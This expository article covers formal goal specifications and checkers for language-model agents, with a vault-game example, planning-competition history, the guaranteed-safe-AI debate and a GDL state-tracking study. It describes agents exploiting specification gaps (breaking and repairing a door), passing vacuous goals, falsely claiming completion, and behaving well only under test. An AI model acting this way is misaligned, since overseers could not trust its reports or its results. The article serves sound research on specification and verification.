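# Formal task specifications for language-model agents: executable goal conditions and how reliably they are followed and checked

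## Goal conditions, action schemas and how a program checks them

A formal task specification describes a task in a notation that a program can evaluate. It lists the relevant properties of the world, what each action requires and changes, and a condition that becomes true when the task is complete. Planning researchers have written robot tasks this way since about 1970, and researchers now use the same notations to instruct and grade language-model agents. Games are a common setting for this work because their rules are exact and the game program holds a full record of what is true at each moment.

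*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a system in which a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) chooses and orders tool calls, sub-tasks or robotic actions. Other software carries out each action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next one.

People mostly instruct language-model agents in ordinary sentences. "Bring the gem to the hall" is clear enough to a person, but two judges may disagree about whether an agent has followed it if the gem is on the threshold. A formula settles such cases in advance, rightly or wrongly, and a program can apply it to thousands of attempts. But someone has to write the formula, and the program will apply it exactly as written, including any mistakes.

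### The vault game

In an example game with three rooms, the hero starts in a hall that joins a cellar and a vault. A key is in the cellar, and a gem is in the vault behind a locked door. The hero can move between rooms, pick up and put down objects, unlock the vault door with the key, break the door and repair it. The task is to get the gem into the hall.

In a notation close to PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, the vocabulary, the start and the goal look like this:

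```
(:predicates
  (at ?p)         ; the hero is in room ?p
  (in ?o ?p)      ; object ?o lies in room ?p
  (holding ?o)    ; the hero carries ?o
  (joined ?p ?q)  ; a doorway leads from ?p to ?q
  (locked ?p)     ; the door of ?p is locked
  (broken ?p))    ; the door of ?p is broken

(:init
  (at hall) (in key cellar) (in gem vault) (locked vault)
  (joined hall cellar) (joined cellar hall)
  (joined hall vault)  (joined vault hall))

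(:goal (in gem hall))
```

A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false at a given moment. Names with a question mark are variables. Replacing the variables with actual names gives a fact, such as (in gem hall), or in(gem, hall) in more familiar notation. The `:init` part lists the facts that are true at the start. Under the closed-world assumption, every fact missing from the list is false. Neither broken(vault) nor in(gem, hall) is listed, so both are false at the start.

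Two of the six actions in full:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (joined ?from ?to)
                     (not (locked ?to)))
  :effect (and (at ?to) (not (at ?from))))

(:action unlock
  :parameters (?r)
  :precondition (and (at hall) (locked ?r) (holding key))
  :effect (not (locked ?r)))
```

Each of these is an action schema, a template from which particular actions such as move(hall, cellar) follow when names replace the parameters. The precondition is what must be true before the hero can act. The effect is what the action makes true or false. The other four schemas have the same form:

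| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| take(o, p) | at(p), in(o, p) | holding(o); no longer in(o, p) |
| put(o, p) | at(p), holding(o) | in(o, p); no longer holding(o) |
| break_door(r) | at(hall), locked(r) | broken(r); no longer locked(r) |
| repair_door(r) | at(hall), broken(r) | no longer broken(r) |

No rule limits how much the hero can carry, and a repaired door stays unlocked.

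### States, transitions and valid plans

A state is the set of facts true at one moment. The start state of the vault game has eight of them.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gives the usual formal definition of a planning task as a tuple Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩. S is a set of states, A is a set of actions with all their parameters filled in, γ is a transition function, s₀ is the start state, and G is a set of goal states that does not include s₀. The function γ is partial, meaning that γ(s, a) has no value when action a is forbidden in state s. Otherwise, a is applicable in s, and γ(s, a) is the next state.

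Action schemas are a compact way of writing γ, which would otherwise need a table with a row for every state and action. Let pre(a) be the precondition of a, add(a) the facts that its effect makes true, and del(a) the facts that its effect makes false. Then, for actions as simple as those of the vault game,

γ(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), if pre(a) is true in s,

and γ(s, a) is undefined otherwise. The program takes the old state, strikes out some facts and adds others. Everything else carries over unchanged.

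A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ. Starting from the initial state s₀, it produces the states sᵢ = γ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ). The plan is executable if each aᵢ is applicable in sᵢ₋₁, and valid if it is executable and the last state sₙ belongs to G. A task is solvable if it has at least one valid plan. Removing both the key and the break_door action makes the vault game unsolvable.

Authors rarely list the states in G. They write a goal condition, which is a logical formula, and G is the set of states in which the formula is true. In the vault game, the hero can reach 102 states, and the goal condition in(gem, hall) is true in 24 of them. All 24 count equally as goal states, even though they differ in where the hero stands, where the key is and whether the door is intact.

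A checker is a program that evaluates a condition on what the agent did. It treats a single fact as true if the fact is in the state and false otherwise. A formula `(not F)` is true when F is false, `(and ...)` when every part is true, and `(or ...)` when at least one part is true. For "all objects" or "some object", the checker tries each object in turn, which is possible because the list of objects is finite. Preconditions and goals are the same kind of formula, so the same code can check both.

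Here is the plan that uses the key. The last column shows what the checker would return if it evaluated the goal after each action.

| Step | Action | Facts removed | Facts added | in(gem, hall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | | false |
| 1 | move(hall, cellar) | at(hall) | at(cellar) | false |
| 2 | take(key, cellar) | in(key, cellar) | holding(key) | false |
| 3 | move(cellar, hall) | at(cellar) | at(hall) | false |
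| 4 | unlock(vault) | locked(vault) | | false |
| 5 | move(hall, vault) | at(hall) | at(vault) | false |
| 6 | take(gem, vault) | in(gem, vault) | holding(gem) | false |
| 7 | move(vault, hall) | at(vault) | at(hall) | false |
| 8 | put(gem, hall) | holding(gem) | in(gem, hall) | true |

For each row, the checker tests the precondition in the state above that row, then computes the new state. Before step 5, for example, it confirms that at(hall) and joined(hall, vault) are present and that locked(vault) is absent. After step 8, it confirms that the goal holds and accepts the plan.

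At step 7, the condition is still false even though the hero is standing in the hall with the gem in hand, because only `put` adds in(gem, hall). This may look odd, since most people would say that the gem is in the hall. Whether it is a fault depends on what the author wanted, which the program doesn't check.

Without step 4, the plan fails at the next move because locked(vault) is still true, which makes move(hall, vault) inapplicable, and no later action can make the plan valid. If only step 8 is missing, every action is applicable, but the final state does not satisfy the goal. A success rate does not distinguish between these failures. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues record the first as a precondition violation and the second as a goal not reached, since an agent that ignores a lock has a different problem from one that stops too soon.

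The hero can also reach the goal by breaking the door, which takes only five actions, fewer than the key plan. To rule this out, an author can add a trajectory constraint, which is a condition on the whole sequence of states or actions. For example, to enforce "the door is never broken", the checker tests that (not (broken vault)) holds in every state from s₀ to the last. The specification consists of the goal condition, the action schemas and any trajectory constraints.

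### STRIPS, PDDL, GDL and VAL

The rule that everything else carries over was an answer to the frame problem, the difficulty of representing what an action leaves unchanged. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note from the Stanford Research Institute, starts from an earlier system by Cordell Green that found plans by proving theorems. Green's system needed an explicit axiom for each thing that an action left alone, such as the positions of objects when the robot moves. After every move, it might have to prove again that a given box had not shifted. Nilsson and Fikes proposed to name only the relations that an action affects and to assume that the rest remain valid.

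The journal version of *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) has the scheme in nearly its modern form. Pushing an object k from m to n requires the robot and the object to both be at m. A "delete list" removes those two facts, and an "add list" adds the facts that the robot and the object are at n. The goal of bringing boxes B and C to location a is the formula AT(B, a) ∧ AT(C, a). A STRIPS state could include general laws as well as plain facts, so the program used a theorem prover to check preconditions. In the modern form, states contain only plain facts under a closed-world assumption, so a program can check preconditions by looking up the facts.

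The committee of a 1998 planning competition wrote PDDL as a common language for planning problems, so that every entrant could be given the same ones. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, say it is meant to express the "physics" of a domain, without advice on how to solve problems in it. In their worked example, a briefcase, a dictionary and a paycheck are at home, with the paycheck inside the briefcase. The goal is to have the briefcase and the dictionary at the office and the paycheck at home. Moving the briefcase moves whatever is in it, so a valid plan has to take the paycheck out and put the dictionary in before moving the briefcase.

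PDDL deliberately allows almost any first-order formula in preconditions and goals but forbids "or" in effects. An author cannot write that the key either turns or snaps, so an action in a given state has exactly one outcome and a checker can replay a plan with certainty. The 1998 manual also included "safety constraints", which a plan could violate midway as long as they were true again at the end. Later versions listed by ICAPS, the organisation behind the main planning conference, include PDDL2.1, with numbers and durations, and PDDL3, with trajectory constraints. A plan must satisfy the hard trajectory constraints but may violate the soft ones for a penalty.

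A modern PDDL task is split into a domain file, which holds the types, predicates and action schemas, and a task file, which holds the objects, start state and goal. One domain can therefore serve any number of tasks. For example, a vault game with five cellars would need only a new task file.

GDL, the Game Description Language, grew up separately, for contests in which a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to play it. It covers games with several players, who may move at the same time. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, explain its main features. Reserved words mark the players, the facts of the first state, the legal moves and the facts of the next state. GDL also assumes a closed world, but it lacks PDDL's rule that unmentioned facts persist. The simulator discards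 each state and builds the next one from nothing, so any fact that no rule derives becomes false. In GDL the gem stays in the vault only because of a rule such as

```
(<= (next (in gem vault))
    (true (in gem vault))
    (not (does hero (take gem vault))))
```

which reads: the gem will be in the vault if it is there now and the hero does not take it. Forget that rule, and the gem vanishes after the first move. For a language model the difference matters, because working out the next state in GDL means accounting for everything that stays the same as well as for what changes.

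VAL is the best-known plan checker. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) built it for the third International Planning Competition, where entrants produced several thousand plans, too many to check by hand. It takes a PDDL specification and a plan, replays the plan, and reports whether it is valid. If the plan is flawed, it also suggests how to repair it. Drew McDermott, who chaired the 1998 competition committee, had written a simpler validator for plain sequences of actions. VAL extended this to actions that take time and quantities that change continuously, such as the charge in a spacecraft's battery. For such plans, it has to show that a condition held throughout an interval, not just at its ends.

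Howey and colleagues give another reason for having such a tool. Few people read a formal semantics in detail, and a proof that a planner is correct holds only relative to its authors' own formulation of the language's semantics. A shared validator gives everyone the same interpretation, though not necessarily the correct one, since VAL is itself a large C++ program and PDDL is ambiguous in places.

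### Goals that people invent, written as programs

Planning competitions use goals that experts designed for planners, and simulators of household chores use goals in much the same style. *Language Models Meet World Models* (Xiang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) expresses "set up table" as the pair ON(fork, table) and ON(plate, table). Its search program earns 2 points when a step makes a goal fact true, loses 0.1 for each step, and removes each achieved fact from the list. Because of that removal, a plan that laid the fork and later took it away would keep its points, so this reward differs from a goal condition, which requires both facts to be true in the final state.

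Goals that people make up for themselves are a harder test of the notation. In *Goals as reward-producing programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), participants looked around a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and invented single-player games to play there. The researchers collected 98 games in plain English and translated each by hand into a language derived from PDDL. Every program has a preferences section, which describes how to play, and a scoring section, which turns satisfied preferences into points. Setup instructions and a condition for ending the game are optional.

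Most of these games concern events, so a formula about the final state would not capture them. A ball in a bin may have been thrown or placed there. The language therefore adds words for time, such as "once", "then" and "until", to predicates such as `in`, `on` and `agent_holds`. A throw is written as a sequence in which the player holds the ball, then the ball is in motion, then it is in the bin. A program in this language runs on a trace, the recorded series of states and actions, and returns a score. One participant's game involved throwing blocks from the rug onto the desk, with two trajectory constraints that nobody had asked for. The player could not leave the rug or break anything on the desk.

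The five most common structures made up 47.5% of all structure occurrences in the programs, though half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once. Davidson and colleagues concede that their translation is unlikely to be lossless. Specialists who knew both the room and the language did the translation, so the 98 programs show that such goals can be written in this form, but not that writing them is easy.

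Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build whatever they like, gives a sense of where the method runs out. Todd, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Goal Creation and Evaluation in Open-Ended Games*, asked 50 people for goals and then for harder versions of the same goals. Each goal program has an end condition, and may have a start condition and constraints that hold in between. Jumping from a mountain into water starts in a mountain region and ends with the player on water, and the player must not touch the ground on the way. The vault task fits the same mould:

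```
(:goal fetch_gem
  (:start (at hall))
  (:end   (in gem hall))
  (:constraints (continuous (not (broken vault)))))
```

The researchers could translate only 100 of the 150 goals they selected for closer study, even though the instructions had asked participants for goals whose success could be measured objectively. A richer set of predicates might cover some of the other 50, but "Build a house" would also need someone to define a house, because Minecraft has no objective definition of one.

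A program's length is also a poor guide to how difficult the task is. In the Minecraft language, the programs for crafting a wooden sword and a diamond sword have the same structure, but almost any player can craft the wooden sword, while the diamond sword takes a long chain of intermediate steps.

### Where the specification sits

An experimenter who has written a specification can use it in three ways.

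A formal specification can appear only in the agent's prompt. The model reads the rules and the goal and acts, and then the same model, a second model or a person judges the outcome. No program evaluates the formula, so its precision helps only as far as the model or person reading it applies it. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) objects to letting one model both act under a specification and decide whether it has satisfied it.

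The formal specification can be kept in a hidden checker. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used a language model to turn their PDDL files into prose briefs, which they compared with the originals by hand. The agents under test receive only the prose, while the checker uses the PDDL to determine whether each action is applicable and whether the goal is reached. This setup comes closest to how people instruct agents, but it makes failures harder to diagnose, because an agent that walks into a locked door may have planned badly or misread the brief.

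Both the model and the checker can also be given the formal specification. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, put the PDDL domain and task files into the prompt and run VAL on the plan the model returns. Świechowski and colleagues do the equivalent with GDL, comparing the model's answers with those of an exact simulator. Because the model and checker use the same text, a loose paraphrase can't explain a wrong answer.

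Putting the formal text in the prompt also lets researchers use obfuscation as a control, which they can't do with prose. They replace meaningful names with arbitrary ones and leave the logic unchanged, so the goal (in gem hall) might become (xq7 b2 m9). A conventional planner does equally well on both versions because it doesn't use the names' meanings. A language model may rely on what it learned in training about keys and locks, and the gap between its two scores roughly indicates how much.

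### Four links that can break

There are four steps between what a person wants and a verdict that the task is done, and each can fail even when the other three work. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for agents, and describe this pipeline as fragile at every stage.

The author of a specification may write something other than what they meant. If the owner of the vault wants the gem in the hall and the door intact, then in(gem, hall) omits the requirement about the door. The risk grows when a language model translates someone's English into a formula, because the formula can be grammatical and still mean the wrong thing.

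The written rules may not match the world the agent acts in. Suppose the game's code gives the hero one free hand, but the author of the schemas overlooked this. The eight-step plan is still valid by the definition above, but it fails in the game at step 6 because the hero is holding the key. VAL would still approve the plan because it checks the steps against the schemas without running the game.

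An agent can also fail to follow correct rules it has been given. It may try to enter the vault without unlocking it, lose track of where it left the key, or stop at step 7 with the gem still in hand. Most experiments on planning with language models are designed to measure this link from specification to agent behaviour.

The last link is from behaviour to verdict. A checker can pass a task that the agent did not do (a false positive) or fail one that it did (a false negative). A checker that evaluated the vault goal before the game had finished processing the final `put` would produce a false negative. One that searched the agent's closing message for "the gem is in the hall" would produce a false positive whenever the agent was mistaken. *Who Holds the Pen?* describes an agent that makes this mistake, claiming completion before the specified state exists.

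## What a satisfied goal condition proves, and what it leaves open

Unless the checker has a bug, its acceptance of the eight-step key plan proves that the hero can take those eight actions in that order under the written action schemas, and that the resulting state contains in(gem, hall). An experimenter usually also wants to conclude that the gem is in the hall of the actual game and that the owner of the vault got what they wanted. The first conclusion holds only if the predicates and schemas match the game, and the second only if the goal condition captures the owner's wishes. The checker cannot test either condition, because it takes the specification as given.

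### Three goals for the same vault

Suppose the owner wants the gem in the hall and the door left alone. An author might write this in any of three ways.

| Condition | Shortest valid plan | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| in(gem, hall) at the end | break the door, enter, take the gem, return, put it down | 5 |
| in(gem, hall) and not broken(vault) at the end | the same, plus a repair | 6 |
| in(gem, hall) at the end, and not broken(vault) in every state | fetch the key, unlock, enter, take the gem, return, put it down | 8 |

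With in(gem, hall) alone, breaking the door is a perfectly valid plan. An author who notices the damage might add (not (broken vault)) to the goal, but this costs the hero only one more action, because repair_door removes broken(vault) and the last state then holds no trace of the break. The hero has to go down to the cellar for the key only when the author turns the requirement into a trajectory constraint, which in PDDL3 looks like this:

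```
(:goal (in gem hall))
(:constraints (always (not (broken vault))))
```

A more elaborate formula about the final state would not help. In one run, the hero breaks the door, repairs it and fetches the gem. In another, the hero uses the key, brings out the gem, carries the key back to the cellar and returns to the hall. Both runs end in the same state, with the hero and gem in the hall, the key in the cellar, and the door intact and unlocked. Any formula is either true or false in that state, so it accepts both runs or rejects both.

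A workaround is to record the history in the state. The author adds a predicate was_broken, which break_door makes true and no action makes false. Requiring (not (was_broken vault)) in the final state then enforces the same requirement as the trajectory constraint. This helps when the checker can read only the last state, but the author has to foresee which events will matter, and the game has to keep the record. The strictest condition is also not always the right one. If the owner would accept a well-repaired door, "never broken" fails some runs that should pass.

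An agent that wandered about at random might find the key before it tried the door. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will always break the door under the bare goal, and the reason has little to do with vaults. Let A be the set of runs that the specification accepts and W the set that the owner would accept, and suppose that W lies inside A. The minimum over a larger set cannot exceed the minimum over a smaller one, so

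min cost over A ≤ min cost over W.

If the inequality is strict, as it is here (5 < 8), the owner wanted none of the shortest accepted runs. A perfect planner will therefore always take an unwanted shortcut, though a weak one may miss it. The inequality is probably strict quite often, because the requirements that people forget to write down tend to take effort to meet.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) connects this problem with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper concludes that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system pursuing it is good at planning. A language model does not necessarily plan the shortest path to its goal. It may fetch the key simply because vaults in its training text open with keys. In that case, the specification did not cause the good behaviour,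 which may not last.

### Goals that are true too early, or never

The formal definition of a planning task excludes the start state from the goal states G, but an author can still write a goal formula that is already true at the start. `(not (broken vault))` on its own is an example. A goal that requires something of every object in the hall is another, because the hall starts empty. The closed-world assumption can cause the same problem, since it treats any fact the author forgets to list as false. If the author writes the goal `(not (in gem vault))` but leaves `(in gem vault)` out of the start state, the goal is true before the agent acts. This is one way an agent that does nothing can pass a benchmark task.

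Even with a correct start state, `(not (in gem vault))` is a poor way to write "get the gem out of the vault". The `take` action removes `(in gem vault)`, so the hero satisfies the goal after three actions, while still in the vault holding the gem.

Running the checker once on the start state shows whether the goal is already true. Goals that no run can reach are harder to detect. A program can tell from the formula alone that (and (locked vault) (not (locked vault))) is always false. But an owner who wants the gem in the hall and the vault locked again might write (and (in gem hall) (locked vault)). This goal is logically consistent, but it is true in none of the 102 reachable states because no action locks a door. Detecting the problem requires a search through the states. That is trivial for 102 states, but twenty more independent yes-or-no facts would multiply the number by about a million.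 Until someone finds the fault in the goal, every agent fails the task, and the failures seem to reflect the agents' ability.

Authors usually respond to an unwelcome plan by adding a requirement with `and`. A state satisfies (and F H) only if it satisfies F, so an added conjunct can shrink the set of accepted states but never enlarge it. Adding (not (broken vault)) to in(gem, hall) cuts the 24 goal states of the vault game to 12, and adding (in key cellar) as well leaves 3. An addition of this kind can remove false positives and cannot create any, but it can create false negatives and cannot remove any. (Inside a `not`, the effect is the reverse.)

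A reasonable requirement can rule out the wrong plan. An author might add the requirement about the key for tidiness, so that the key ends up where it started. The eight-step plan then fails because the hero finishes with the key in hand. The break-and-repair plan still passes, in six actions, because the key never left the cellar.

### What a checker can decide before the run ends

"Never broken" fails permanently once the door breaks, because the record of the run will always contain that state, so the checker can reject the run immediately. However long the hero takes, "eventually in(gem, hall)" remains undecided until the gem reaches the hall, because the next few actions might bring it there.

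| Condition | Can the record so far refute it? | Can the record so far confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| broken(vault) never holds | yes, once the door breaks | no |
| in(gem, hall) holds eventually | no | yes, once the gem is there |
| in(gem, hall) holds at the end | no | no |

A final-state goal cannot be judged satisfied or violated until the run ends, since the hero may put the gem down in the hall and then pick it up again. A checker also cannot enforce "not broken at the end" by stopping the hero at the door, because a repair may still follow.

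These verdicts are based on the record alone. A checker that also has the action schemas can sometimes reject "eventually" early, by showing that no continuation reaches the goal. If the vault game had a pit that swallowed the gem, for example, the checker could reject the run as soon as the gem fell in. In the actual game, the hero can reach the goal from all 102 states, so the checker can never reject a run this way. A deadline also makes "eventually" refutable, since "within 20 actions" fails if the goal has not been reached by the twentieth action.

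Researchers in formal methods call a "never" condition a safety property and an "eventually" condition a liveness property. Writers on AI use "safety" more loosely. Dalrymple and colleagues use it for the most important specifications of correct behaviour. Dantas and colleagues use "safety property" for any temporal formula that a program evaluates on a finite plan, even one that can be refuted only when the run ends.

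The same asymmetry appears in text generation. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) scores a partial text x with a function φ and assumes that φ(x) = 0 implies φ(xy) = 0 for every continuation y. Once a partial text scores zero, the program can abandon it and use its computing time on others. A violated "never" condition is permanent in the same way, whereas an unmet "eventually" condition may still be satisfied later.

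Whether a rule constrains tool calls or states affects what a program can enforce before a call runs. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) defines rules over the sequence of tool calls. Before each call runs, the program adds it to the record and checks whether it would violate a rule no matter what follows. A rule that every search must eventually lead to a citation cannot fail this check, because the citation could still come later, so the program evaluates that rule when the run ends. To enforce a constraint on states in advance, a program must also predict the state that the call will produce. It can refuse break_door(vault) because the schema lists broken(vault) as an effect, but if the schema is wrong, the program can detect the violation only after the call has run.

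An agent that stands still satisfies the constraint "never break a door", so satisfying a "never" constraint means little unless the agent must also reach a goal. Dantas and colleagues measure both with the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly while satisfying the safety property.

### From the model to the game

The checker's input determines which parts of a specification must match the game. A wrong schema can make VAL's verdict wrong. A checker that reads the final state from the running game doesn't need the schemas, because the game has already computed the effects, but its predicates must still mean what the author thinks they mean. For example, the program might compute in(gem, hall) by testing whether the gem's coordinates fall inside a rectangle. If that rectangle overlaps the vault, the checker can report that the gem is in the hall when it never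 left the vault.

Errors in a model also differ in which conclusions they undermine. If the game gives the hero only one free hand and the schemas leave out this limit, a key plan can pass the check against the model and still fail in play. Now suppose the game also has no way to break a door, and a program has searched the model and proved that no run leads to a broken one. This result holds for the game too, because every run of the one-handed game is also a run of the more permissive model. A model that allows too much can make a particular plan look workable when it isn't, but a proof about all of its runs remains sound. Such a proof may fail to carry over when the model omits an action, for example if the hero can kick the door but no schema describes kicking.

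A sound overapproximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and perhaps more. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. This prediction can be correct without being exact, and correctness is enough for many safety purposes.

### The guaranteed-safety argument

A check on one run covers only that run. An agent that has fetched the key a thousand times may still break the door on its next attempt. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees that cover all of a system's possible behaviour, and they propose three components to provide them. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or proves an upper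 limit on the probability that it does not. In the vault game, the action schemas are the world model, and "never broken" is a safety specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case with the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its precautions within a day. Testers may miss a failure, inputs change after deployment, and a system might behave well only when it detects a test. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

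One scale ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. Standardised tests are at level 2, strong guarantees begin at level 8, and a sound bound on the probability of failure is at level 9. A benchmark of a thousand vault tasks is therefore at level 2, even if all of its checker's verdicts are correct.

Critics accept that formal proofs are mathematically valid but doubt that they can guarantee what happens in the physical world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson gives the example of the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of bugs in its own code, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed or that the computer would not short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software,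 so on these figures perfect software would still leave a failure rate of about 40%. Dickson adds that engineers who model bridges or drones get estimates rather than proofs, which somewhat weakens the comparison with bridges as an argument for formal proof.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough, so the approach moves the problem without solving it. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out directly what could go wrong.

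### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But this guarantee weakens quickly as plans get longer. With ε at 1%, the lower bound is 92% for eight steps, 37% for a hundred and less than 0.005% for a thousand.

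One remedy is to verify only a couple of steps ahead. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design that makes this possible with two controllers, in which the advanced one stays in charge only while a simple backup could still return the system to safety. This seems sound wherever a safe fallback exists. Standing still is always an option for the hero of the vault game, but not for an aircraft in flight.

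The two sides also disagree about how detailed a model has to be. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would take a simulation of the whole body over years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered a single minimal cell for 20 simulated minutes. Proponents of guarantees reply that a guarantee can rest on a narrower question. To show that a virus cannot infect humans, it would be enough to test each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, in a tiny patch of membrane. This test would also forbid some useful gene therapies, and its proponents concede that the full screening system they have in mind is beyond current capabilities. Dickson therefore overstates the modelling that a guarantee needs, but the narrower guarantee would not cover a sequence that someone inserts into human DNA by gene editing, which Dickson also lists as a danger.

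Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that the world is predictable enough to model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that gives this some support. Their agent pursues goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, then an algorithm can recover P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

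√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error on a probability of 0.5 is at most about 0.11, and longer goals tighten the bound. The theorem assumes a finite world that the agent observes completely and whose rules don't change. A more awkward limit for safety is that the bound is loose relative to small probabilities. If P is 0.001, the same formula allows an error of nearly 0.007, more than six times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that a capable agent need not have learned rare transitions, and many of the worst accidents would involve them.

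Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so having assumptions is no reason to fault formal methods alone. But making assumptions explicit doesn't show that they are good enough. Evidence for that has to come from use, and it is mixed. Nora Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme thesis of the British research agency ARIA, that formally verified components held up under sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

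Most of this objection does not apply to games. The program is the world, its state at any moment is finite, and an author can read the rules in its code or extract the facts from its memory. Mismatches between the model and the game still occur, but an author can find them by running the same actions in both and comparing the results, which nobody can do exhaustively for a human body or an economy.

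### Can anyone write down what people want?

Games offer less protection here because the break-and-repair plan exploits a gap in the author's formula, and would do so even in a perfect model. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" has disputed edge cases, and that whether advice is harmful may depend on countless facts about the person who receives it. Dickson gives the example of misinformation, which can consist of a genuine photograph in a misleading context.

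The main reply is that a safety specification need not contain everything people value. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 to level 7, where level 7 would encode all that humans might want in every context. Level 3 covers hand-written conditions for limited properties, such as "never broken". *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the usual specification as a reach-avoid problem, in which the system must reach certain states and stay out of others. It also grants that the method suits chatbots poorly, because natural language is too open, and suits power grids or supply chains better.

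An author who cannot list every bad outcome can permit only actions known to be harmless. In the vault game, these might be moving, taking, putting and unlocking. This rule is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so it will also forbid some harmless actions.

AI systems may help find the gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using them to generate cases that satisfy one candidate specification but not another. If the candidates were in(gem, hall) with and without the constraint, such a tool could show the author the five-action plan to accept or reject. People often recognise a bad plan more easily than they foresee one. But the method can only reveal problems that the model's predicates can describe. If no predicate describes a scratch on the gem, no formula can forbid scratching it, and no generated counterexample will reveal the problem.

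Since 2024, proofs have become easier to write much faster than specifications have. Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that a language model need not be trustworthy to write proofs, because a small proof checker rejects the invalid ones. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple adds that such a checker is harder to game than a set of tests, since the proof has to cover every case. Anthropic reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

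Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proving scales up, so people must audit these most carefully. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs for the 123 libraries, for example, cover chosen entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a modelled processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs provably exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A library that always returned the wrong answer could satisfy that specification if no assertion tested the answer.

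## Experiments on applying formal game rules one step at a time

Even a correct specification is of little use to an agent that can't work out what the rules imply. Before a model can plan, it has to know which actions the rules allow and what is true after each one. Researchers can test this separately from planning by giving a model the rules and a state, asking for the next state, and comparing the answer with a simulator's. Świechowski and colleagues did this in February 2026 with the GDL rules of 35 games.

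### Four tasks and two scores

The study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, GPT-OSS 120B from OpenAI and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. All four came out between December 2024 and August 2025, so the results apply to models from that period. Each prompt contained the complete GDL text of a game and an instruction to return only the answer, with no worked examples.

In the simplest task, the model receives a state and one move for each player, and returns the next state. In another, it receives a state and lists every legal action for each player. In the longer tasks, the model is not given a state, so it must derive the start state from the rules. It then either applies a given sequence of moves and returns the final state, or chooses its own legal moves, which need not be good ones, and returns them with the final state.

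The overlap score, or Jaccard index, is the number of facts that the answer shares with the correct state divided by the number of facts that appear in either. In a GDL version of the vault game, the state after the hero walks to the cellar would have four facts: at(cellar), in(key, cellar), in(gem, vault) and locked(vault). The doorways are not part of the state because they never change. An answer that listed all four facts but also kept at(hall) would score 4/5, or 0.8. The exact-match score counts only answers with an overlap of 1, so this answer would fail. An answer that the program cannot parse, or that contains an illegal action in a task that asks for actions, scores zero on both.

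Exact match is the better measure for anyone relying on the predicted state, because one wrong fact can change what happens next. If at(hall) remains after the hero has moved to the cellar, a hero who picks up the key will seem able to unlock the vault from there.

| Exact-match rate, average over 35 games | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
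| All legal actions | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| State after five given moves | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| State after five moves of its own | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

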